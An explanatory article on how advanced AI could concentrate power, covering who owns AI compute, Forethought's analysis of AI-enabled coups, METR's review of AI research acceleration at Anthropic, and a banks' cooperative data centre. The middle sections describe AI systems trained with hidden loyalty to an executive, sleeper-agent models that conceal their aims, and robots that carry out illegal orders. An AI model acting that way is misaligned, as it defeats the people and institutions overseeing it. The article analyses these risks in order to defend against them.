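# Power concentration from advanced AI and measures to prevent it, from community-owned data centres to resource disclosure

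## Who owns and controls the computing behind AI

Power concentration means that a small group gains great and largely unchecked influence over decisions that affect everyone else. In writing on artificial intelligence, the term covers several worries, chiefly that advanced AI might give a few companies, officials or individuals lasting control over economies and governments. Some researchers think a group could use AI to seize power outright. Others start with who owns the computers. Training and running AI models takes an enormous amount of computing capacity, which the industry calls compute, and a handful of companies own most of it.

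There are several proposals for spreading that control, or at least its benefits. Users could own data centres as a cooperative. Towns could bargain with companies that want to build data centres nearby. Legislators could make operators report their energy and water use. Governments could buy their own computers, tighten competition rules, take shares in AI companies or build AI jointly with other governments. The effects of these measures would depend on how the industry works now and who controls each part of it.

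### From chip to chatbot

AI chips are processors that do vast amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Nvidia's designs supply about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. Nearly all of these companies have their chips made by TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates almost every leading AI chip. TSMC relies on three makers of high-bandwidth memory (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron), and making chips this advanced requires lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, identifies these firms as the main chokepoints of supply. Concentration is higher at these chokepoints than at any later stage of the supply chain.

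An AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven. A data centre is a building that houses servers, powers and cools them, and links them together. Some owners use the machines for their own work, while others, called cloud companies, rent them out over the internet. A developer that has bought or rented enough machines can train a model, which produces a long list of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Chatbots, coding agents and other applications are built on top of it.

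*Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) divides AI into four layers: compute (chips, data centres and power), cloud services, models and applications. It criticises an essay in which Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised to distribute "superintelligence" widely. Zuckerberg wrote mostly about models and applications, and Goodman objects that giving people models does little for their independence if the same few companies still decide how to allocate compute. The objection has merit but can be overstated, because an open-weight model, whose weights anybody may download, does free its users from the developer. They still need machines to run it, but they can choose among suppliers, and the value of that freedom depends on how many suppliers there are.

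Owning machines, renting them and controlling a model are separate powers. The owner chooses who rents the machines, sets the price, decides what to build next and gets the machines back when the lease ends. The renter decides what the machines compute during the lease. Whoever controls a model decides who may use it and on what terms, and can move it to another owner's machines.

The company that owns a data centre is not always the one that uses it. Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX (formerly the separate company xAI), which develops frontier models, those among the most capable of their time. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor, Colossus 2, to Anthropic, a competing frontier developer, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

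Other contracts divide control and revenue differently. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines and sells access to them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that OpenAI may have no operational control over those machines, in which case it could not switch them to research. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from these sales until a renegotiation in April 2026 and has received none since. When cloud companies sell Anthropic's models, Anthropic pays for the compute, books all the revenue and gives the cloud companies a share, reportedly about half the gross margin.

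### Five companies with 71%

According to the best public estimate, from Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (known in the industry as the hyperscalers) together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google is the largest owner by a wide margin, with about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

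Epoch converts chips of different makes into H100-equivalents so that it can add them up. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chip companies had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The hyperscalers' 71% comes to about 14 million, which leaves under 6 million for everyone else: SpaceX, Chinese firms, government laboratories, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and businesses that buy their own machines.

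No company publishes a list of who bought which chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership indirectly. It begins with total sales, which it works out from the chip designers' reported revenue, average prices and occasional disclosures. It then assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and divides Nvidia's among its customers. Nvidia has told investors several times that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia have estimated each customer's share. They estimate, for instance, that Microsoft accounts for around 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, which becomes about 21% of data-centre revenue once Epoch excludes gaming chips and similar products.

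Epoch then compares the result with each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. The estimate for Meta failed this check. If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of its capital spending in 2025, when it was investing heavily in AI. Epoch therefore raised the share to about 13%.

In April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That probably explains why Epoch AI at one point gave the five companies' share as "about two-thirds", up from about 60%. Their 14.2 million H100-equivalents are 68% of the inflated total of 21 million and 71% of the corrected total of 20 million.

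These estimates have several limits. The H100-equivalent measures theoretical performance, while actual performance depends on the task. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that its sales totals cover only the largest designers, do not subtract retired chips, and include chips still awaiting installation. Most of its intervals for sales span a factor of about two. The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch also defines ownership loosely. It credits a technology company with machines that outside investors may partly own through a joint venture, and credits rented machines to the cloud company rather than the tenant. These limits make the exact figures imprecise, but they seem unlikely to overturn the finding that five companies hold well over half.

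The figure is also becoming dated, because Epoch has published no later share and the stock has grown quickly since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It is hard to tell whether the share has risen or fallen. Nvidia said that customers other than the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, and Anthropic planned to buy its own TPUs, which would no longer count as Google's. But the hyperscalers were planning to increase capital spending by roughly 70% for another year.

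*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes how large machines for AI began as tools for science and became industrial equipment. Companies rapidly expanded their share of total performance, while the share held by governments and universities fell. Governments outside the United States support some investments in the national interest, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", but these made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 and seem to leave most of the machines in company hands.

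### OpenAI and Anthropic are tenants

Ownership is a poor guide to who uses the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI companies, own almost none of the compute they depend on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five best-equipped frontier developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and running models.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
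|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world's compute depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were already running. If chips enter service three months after sale, about 16 million were running, and the five developers had 38% of them. If the lag is six months, the total is 12 million and their share is 51%. Epoch AI considers three months a reasonable reference case and concluded that the five probably used less than half.

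The remaining compute has many uses. Google and Meta run large models that choose which advertisements and posts people see. Smaller developers train their own models, cloud customers run open-weight ones, and some compute goes to biology and image generation. This is mildly reassuring about concentration, because frontier developers don't control a lot of the world's compute. However, the same five owners hold much of it, and frontier developers' share may grow. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch calculates that if two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and around 80% after five. Epoch calls this illustration naive and doubts that chip factories and investors could sustain such growth for long.

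### Turning gigawatts into chips

OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it used had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimated the number of chips from this capacity to produce the OpenAI figure in the table. This method is useful because outsiders can often learn how much electricity a site draws when they cannot learn what is inside it.

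Estimating a data centre's computing capacity from its power supply starts with how much power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. Epoch AI puts an H100 at 1,453 watts. The newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so it uses 826 watts per H100-equivalent. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents in a building full of H100s, or about 1,210 in one full of GB200s.

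OpenAI rents both kinds. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before, and arrives at about 1.48 chips of the H100's generation for every newer one. The average for the mix is then:

(1.48 × 1,453 W + 1 × 2,090 W) ÷ (1.48 × 1.00 + 1 × 2.53) ≈ 1,060 W per H100-equivalent

That is about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts would support about 1.8 million. Epoch's full model also accounts for older chips, rounding, and uncertainty about exactly what OpenAI was measuring. Its median estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each.

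Uncertainty about what OpenAI measured affects the estimate more than rounding does. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably meant the power its computing equipment draws, and gives a 10% chance that it meant everything the buildings draw, including cooling. If it meant the whole buildings, less power was left for the chips, and the estimate falls by up to about 30%. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, converts between the two. Epoch also favours the equipment-only reading because OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion, converted using rental prices, implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the estimate from electricity.

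At 1.1 kilowatts each, the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would need 22 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone. Epoch describes the total as "tens of gigawatts", comparable to the peak demand of New York State. However, a figure in megawatts that doesn't specify the type of chip leaves the amount of compute uncertain by a factor of about 1.8.

### Four questions for any measure

To judge whether a measure spreads power over AI, one can ask who owns the machines, who decides what they are used for, who gets the income, and who can see what is going on. A measure can change one of these without changing the others. A rule that makes data centres save water may be excellent but change none of them.

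SpaceX owns Colossus 1, and Anthropic decides what to run there. Which of them has more power depends on the length of the lease and how easily each could find another partner. Chips were scarce in 2026 and rental prices rose by about 30%, so owners could find new tenants more easily than tenants could find other chips to rent. A long contract weakens the owner's advantage while it lasts, and OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts.

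Cloud companies and chip designers collect a large part of what customers pay for AI, whichever developer is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Anthropic's bill for computing and related infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports. At the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI could find a breakdown, chips and computing time made up 54% to 62% of all spending.

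The public knows little about how AI companies use their computing power. OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its compute over time in terms of electricity. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta has given no hard numbers on how it divides its machines between frontier AI and advertising, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate of the split "pretty rough". Researchers fill some of the gap with satellite images and building permits. Using these, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026. Satellite images can show that a building has gone up and how much cooling equipment stands beside it, but not who is renting the machines inside or what they are running on them.

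## How AI could let a few people take power, and the case for central control

Owning most of the world's AI chips makes a company rich and gives it a say over who can build AI, but it doesn't let the company overrule a court or command an army. Some researchers think advanced AI could give a small group that much power, mainly because it could replace human labour. So far, anyone seizing a country has needed soldiers, officials and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers what would happen if machines could do all of this work. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very capable AI.

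### Replacing the people a coup needs

The AI in question would surpass top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer systems. It could also control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. The AI of 2025 was far from this, but many researchers and industry leaders find it plausible within five or ten years.

The number of AI copies matters as well as their skill. If AI in 2030 needs about as much computation as a human brain for the same thinking, Forethought estimates that one company could afford to run 1 billion to 10 billion copies. Each would work around the clock, about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so together they would do the work of 5 billion to 50 billion people. If AI instead needs a hundred times as much computation as a brain, the copies would do the work of 50 million to 500 million people, which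 is still far more than any army has.

Coups could become easier if a high official had AI systems that obeyed no one else. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists on obedience, and the designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. Some robots would then carry out an illegal order that human soldiers might have refused. Such a design would meet resistance, since armies care a great deal about chains of command. But the head of state has real authority to appeal to, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is.

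An AI system's loyalty could also be hidden. If AI had replaced most of the engineers at an AI company, the chief executive could order those systems to build a successor that was secretly loyal to the chief executive. That successor could pass the loyalty on to later models, including ones that armies and ministries eventually buy. Researchers have already built demonstration models, known as sleeper agents, that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover, and putting it into a major model unnoticed would have been very difficult. Detection will probably improve too, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or may not see enough of its training data.

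A few people might also have the strongest AI to themselves. The number of frontier developers will probably shrink as training gets more expensive, automated research widens the leader's advantage, and governments consider merging AI projects for security. Access within each company could narrow as well. Developers will probably withhold the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking, from the public and many of their own employees, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand them. Someone with that access would have better advice than any opponent and could more easily plant hidden loyalties undetected.

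Loyal AI threatens a government only after its army or civil service has come to rely on AI. Exclusive access could be dangerous without such reliance, but only if the gap between the best AI and everyone else's is very large. But a would-be ruler may not need to control the whole army. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough when other forces did not intervene. Coup attempts have been rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same. It is unclear what would replace these safeguards in an automated army.

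The paper recommends that developers include rules against misuse in their documents on model behaviour. For example, models should follow the law and refuse to help anyone get round security or plant a hidden loyalty. Contracts with governments should contain similar terms. Independent groups should test whether models follow the rules, auditors should search the models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and security should protect against even senior executives. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Developers should also share their strongest systems with several independent bodies.

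A leader with enough power to attempt a coup may also be able to cancel an audit. Forethought accepts this but expects the measures to help anyway, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own and people who stand to lose information or influence will resist. Many would-be usurpers may also act only if an easy chance came along. These points are reasonable, but they apply best before anyone has a decisive advantage. The measures would let more people see what is going on and limit what those in charge can decide, but they would leave the machines and their income with the present owners.

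### Wages, taxes and public understanding

Power could end up in few hands without a coup. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, covers other routes as well. Power today is unequal but fairly dispersed. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. No single institution makes all the important decisions, so someone who took over one government would be far from controlling everything. Hadshar thinks power grabs, economic forces and interference with public understanding could each concentrate power, and that they would reinforce one another.

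The economic argument is that if AI can do most jobs, employers have less reason to pay people, and more of the income goes to those who own the machines. Large undertakings would also stop depending on large workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Employers on that scale have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable, which they wouldn't need to do if AI systems did the work.

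AI could also make governments less dependent on taxing their citizens. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and reasonably happy, because such citizens work productively, pay more tax and rarely rebel. That reason would weaken if most revenue came from a few AI companies, and ministers would have more reason to please those companies. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live off natural resources to become less accountable to the people they no longer need to tax. Elections might continue, but events could move too fast for them to have much influence.

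In Hadshar's most extreme economic case, one company or country keeps a monopoly on advanced AI and grows faster than the rest of the world until it owns nearly everything. Hadshar calls these economic routes quite speculative, and this one would require the monopoly to last a long time. The effect on wages and taxes requires much less, because several competing AI companies could together produce it without anyone breaking the law.

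Most people would want to stop such changes if they understood them. But companies and officials may hide what they are doing, and AI could advance too quickly for outsiders to follow. People may come to rely on AI for advice, and an AI adviser could favour its maker's interests because the maker trained it to or because nobody checked. Companies could also aim personalised lobbying at each member of a legislature. Researchers have studied this route least, and it is not yet clear how much better than people AI will get at persuasion. Hadshar thinks such interference probably wouldn't concentrate power on its own but could keep people from noticing and resisting the changes that do.

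Power gained in any of these ways could last. Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need people's labour and can't always defeat resistance by force, and human dictators eventually die. An automated state might be able to run without people's labour, put down any uprising and outlive any human dictator.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The most extreme of these outcomes depend on one developer getting far ahead and staying there. The usual reason to expect this is a feedback loop in which AI helps develop better AI, which then helps more. Whether the leader's advantage grows depends on how the rate of growth changes over time, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for economies.

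Suppose two companies follow the same path and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the leader's relative advantage grows. On a hyperbolic path, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before a date at which the curve would reach infinity. The leader is 1.1 times as capable when the follower has five years left, twice as capable when the follower has one year left, and seven times as capable when the follower has seven months left. No real process reaches infinity, but a period of such growth would turn a small lead into a large one.

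The best evidence on the feedback loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, its staff studied internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, the team would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.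 METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add together. If each supplied half of the earlier growth, software has to improve three times as fast. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, including about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

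Improving software requires researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

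This is an enormous change for one company, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is leaving others behind, because METR compared it with its own past. OpenAI has published an account of its own research acceleration, and if rivals are speeding up equally, the gap in months may stay the same. METR thought the newest internal models made a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump. It saw no clear sign in its benchmark index of continuous acceleration, which would make a lead grow, but said that evidence Anthropic had redacted made such acceleration more plausible. Anthropic had written earlier, in *When AI builds itself*, that AI able to design its own successor did not yet exist and was not inevitable. Zinner reports that in a securities filing discussed in early November 2026, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress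 due to AI. It based this on internal estimates and expectations of future models, and had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

A developer with better software than its competitors would still need chips. Compute for experiments is one of the two inputs in Cotra's model, and Anthropic rents much of its compute from companies, such as Google and SpaceX, that train competing models. Forethought replies that a developer with a large enough lead could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or even sabotage them. Even a modest lead matters more when research speeds up, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them. If research runs at twice its old speed, a six-month delay in releasing a model holds back what used to be a year of progress.

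Outsiders can hardly judge how large any developer's lead is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump in capability at Mythos Preview, but its unreleased models show the faster pace continuing. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, some of its lead comes from know-how that rivals could copy, and keeping that know-how secret protects the lead but also hides its size.

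METR did gain the right to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Competition and law as protection

Hadshar gives several reasons why power might stay spread without special effort. AI may turn out to be less useful for persuasion or research than people fear. Competition may keep giving ordinary customers better models. Voters, the press and others who hold some power now will try hard to keep it, if they can tell what is happening. And anyone who wants to take over with the help of AI has to trust it not to turn on them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power alone does not show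 that people would be disempowered permanently. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

Competition gives customers alternatives and makes it harder for any one company to dominate, but it does much less to prevent power from concentrating inside each company. Even with three evenly matched developers, a handful of executives at each could still have unrestricted access to the best systems. Forethought considers the risk of a coup serious even then, though lower than with a single developer.

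Law covers this case better because it also binds the executives, but courts and regulators need time and information to enforce it. It therefore protects much better against slow changes that the public can watch than against a fast lead that a company builds in private. The lack of time is harder to fix than the lack of information, because a legislature can require companies to disclose more but can't easily make courts work at the pace of automated research.

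### Fourth among 24 risks

A large survey suggests that many specialists share these worries. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

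For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm expected by 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this first assuming that companies and governments would carry on as before, and then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective countermeasures. Power concentration ("power centralisation" in the study) ranked fourth by average severity.

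| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |

The 0.02-point difference is too small to matter, so fourth place is effectively tied with first. When participants picked their top three concerns from the whole list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Participants expected ordinary countermeasures to help less with power centralisation than with the other three risks in the table. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it.

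The ranking is good evidence that concern is widespread among people who work on AI risk, but poor evidence of how likely a takeover is. The category was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", so people worried about inequality and people worried about dictatorship gave their ratings under the same heading. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide collapse of democracy, which are very different outcomes. The 18% is an average of opinions, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%, and there is no historical record to check it against. Volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and Saeri and colleagues cite research showing that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting.

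The experts were equally worried about competition. Spreading power over AI among more independent developers could also lead to more racing between them.

### Why some would prefer fewer hands

Hadshar opposes concentrating power but sets out several arguments for it. Rival developers can gain by releasing a model sooner and testing it less. A sole developer would not face that pressure, which might reduce the chance that AI escapes human control. Dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons, would stay in one guarded place instead of reaching anyone who can download a model. If one country held all the power, there would be no risk of war between great powers. AI might also make even politically powerless people very rich, and completely secure rulers would have less reason to repress anyone. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everybody might reasonably accept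 a great deal of inequality to prevent it.

Other arguments for keeping AI in few places don't require trusting a single developer. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute considers whether governments could still halt or slow AI development if they decided it was too dangerous. Under the plan Barnett describes, countries would ban any training that uses more than a set amount of compute. They would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing AI unless it was catastrophically dangerous.

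The plan works only while building a dangerous model takes a large, visible group of machines. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open-weight models fit into about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Governments therefore have to act before training, which requires knowing where the chips are.

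Barnett thinks this is getting harder. Chips are spreading to more countries, legally and through smuggling. Researchers keep improving distributed training, which lets many small groups of machines train one model over a network. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, depending on the estimate. A model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 100 after about six years at the slowest rate, or after less than two years at the fastest.

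Governments would struggle to recover chips that had spread widely, and they could not take back a published algorithm. Because nobody knows when the spread would become irreversible, Barnett recommends that governments act early by keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, requiring new chips to prove their location in order to work, and limiting direct purchases by small buyers, who could rent computing over the internet instead. These small buyers would include a town or cooperative that wanted its own AI machines.

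### Few buildings, many owners

Barnett's plan requires machines to be in known locations, but they could have many owners. A cooperative, a city or a university could own machines inside a large monitored site, and citizens could own shares in the company that runs it. The plan would rule out large groups of machines outside monitored sites and discourage small ones. Small buyers could rent access, but the cloud company would still decide who may rent and at what price. Spreading income or legal ownership therefore conflicts with restraint much less than spreading the chips themselves.

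The conflict also depends on scale. A few hundred AI chips in a community data centre are far too few to train a frontier model today, and a registered site is easy to inspect. Such sites would become a problem if distributed training let hundreds of them work together, or if algorithms improved enough for a few hundred chips to suffice. Smuggled chips look more urgent. Even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of the number in China is larger than Barnett's figure for training a frontier model, although the chips may be scattered over many places. The conflict is greatest for open-weight models, because nobody can recall a dangerous one after its release.

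Concentrated ownership can also make restraint harder. Barnett lists the influence of AI companies as one threat to restraint, since they are likely to grow richer, lobby against limits and perhaps use their own AI to sway the public. When five companies own most of the chips, a government can find the chips more easily, but those companies are very powerful opponents if it tries to switch the chips off.

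80,000 Hours responds to the case for a sole developer by arguing that regulation, international agreements and better safety techniques could reduce the same dangers without one. The struggle to become the sole developer might also be more dangerous than ordinary competition, because the losers would lose everything. Some measures both reduce these dangers and help prevent concentrated power. For example, an audit for hidden loyalties makes it harder for either people or AI systems to tamper with a model's goals. Hadshar admits that there are real trade-offs and that it isn't clear whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall. Forethought advises governments to merge AI projects only if they need to do so to reduce other risks, and to build in protections against a coup if they do.

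### Checks that strengthen officials

Restraining companies usually means giving a government more power, but Forethought lists heads of state and military officials alongside company leaders as the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. Hadshar gives the example of government oversight that makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. Barnett's location checks could have a similar effect. If chips stop working unless their location is confirmed, whoever runs the checks might be able to shut down a political opponent's machines as well as a reckless developer's.

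This risk would be greatest in a single national project. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the United States merges its AI developers in the name of security, and the project's director replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only the director. The project's systems then spread through the armed forces, and no outside body has the skill to detect their hidden loyalty. A project run by several states would at least have more than one government watching the director.

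Warnings about AI-enabled power grabs could also backfire by giving ambitious people ideas, or by leading them to act first because they expect their rivals to. Hadshar therefore favours work that is hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, over detailed descriptions of how someone might take power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* also recommends dividing authority within government. It proposes that the legislature have its own technical experts, so that it doesn't rely on the executive's, and that rules forbid using government AI for a party's benefit. Outside evaluators can help without gaining any power to give orders. METR could not direct Anthropic's research, but it could examine the company's data, publish its conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing. Anthropic agreed to give METR that access, but a company with something to hide could refuse unless the law required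 it to let evaluators in.

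## The German banks' cooperative data centre, 1963 to 2015

Audits and disclosure rules let more people monitor the companies that own the computers AI runs on, but they don't change who owns those computers. In a cooperative, the users would own them. From 1963 to 2015, the cooperative GAD eG in Münster, Germany, ran data centres for hundreds of local banks, which owned it. GAD was not an AI company, but advocates of cooperative AI infrastructure study it because its users jointly owned large-scale computing for half a century.

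### Members, votes and prices

A cooperative belongs to its members, who are often its customers too. Each member pays in some capital and usually has one vote at the general assembly, however much it has paid in. In a company limited by shares, votes normally go with the shares, so whoever buys most of them controls the company. Shareholders want dividends and a rising share price, while members of a cooperative like GAD gain mostly as customers, from lower prices or better service. A member who leaves generally gets the paid-in capital back but can't sell the membership to an outsider. Demutualisation converts a cooperative into a company owned by shareholders, which removes that barrier to outside buyers.

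GAD's members were mostly local cooperative banks, called Volksbanken and Raiffeisenbanken. According to *Our cooperative model*, a page by the banks' national association, BVR, 17.8 million of their more than 30 million customers are also members, who own shares in their bank and have a say in running it. The banks' legal form, the registered cooperative or eG, obliges them to advance their members' interests. GAD had the same form, so it had the same duty to its member banks. The banks may not have had equal votes in GAD, because German law lets a cooperative made up mainly of other cooperatives set its own voting rules.

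IBM's *High-performance, dependable network computing works for GAD*, a supplier's case study from 1998, lists 443 GAD members, of which 413 were banks. The rest included five agricultural producers' cooperatives, four central cooperative institutions and two dairy companies.

### Why the banks shared their computers

GAD processed 7.4 million transactions a day in 1997 and managed 20 million accounts in 1998, an average of about 18,000 daily transactions and 48,000 accounts per bank. Even a bank of that size needed systems that ran around the clock and people to write and test the software. At its Münster data centre, GAD ran seven systems for live banking, three for developing software and two for testing it. A bank on its own might have needed one of each, and hundreds of banks would have paid separately for nearly the same software.

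By 2008 GAD served 447 banks. It had ten IBM mainframes, more than 1,800 smaller servers and 244 terabytes of storage, about as much as ten large hard disks hold today. The group employed about 1,500 people and took in €613 million, according to *Die GAD eG in Münster*, a 2010 profile from the Geographische Kommission für Westfalen. That is under €1.4 million per bank, and the average bank must have paid less because the group also had other customers.

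The banks seem to have shared costs mainly through the prices they paid for GAD's services. By 2005 GAD had cut those prices and passed savings from earlier mergers on to its members, according to *IT als Erfolgskomponente* (Genossenschaften für Rheinland und Westfalen, 2005), a report from a conference of bank and IT managers. Some of the savings came from closing sites. In 2005 GAD closed its offices in Lehrte, Koblenz, Oldenburg and Hamburg and moved about 320 jobs to Münster.

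The banks were dissatisfied with their supplier even though they owned it. The head of one member bank, Volksbank Detmold, called the cooperative data centres "quasi-monopolists" and suggested that they pay refunds when their systems were down, according to the newsletter bank intern (2005). The same banker thought the banks were also at fault, and proposed charging them €200 for each new feature they requested. When hundreds of owners share the cost of one system, each has a reason to request features it would not pay for alone.

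### When such a cooperative forms, and what undoes it

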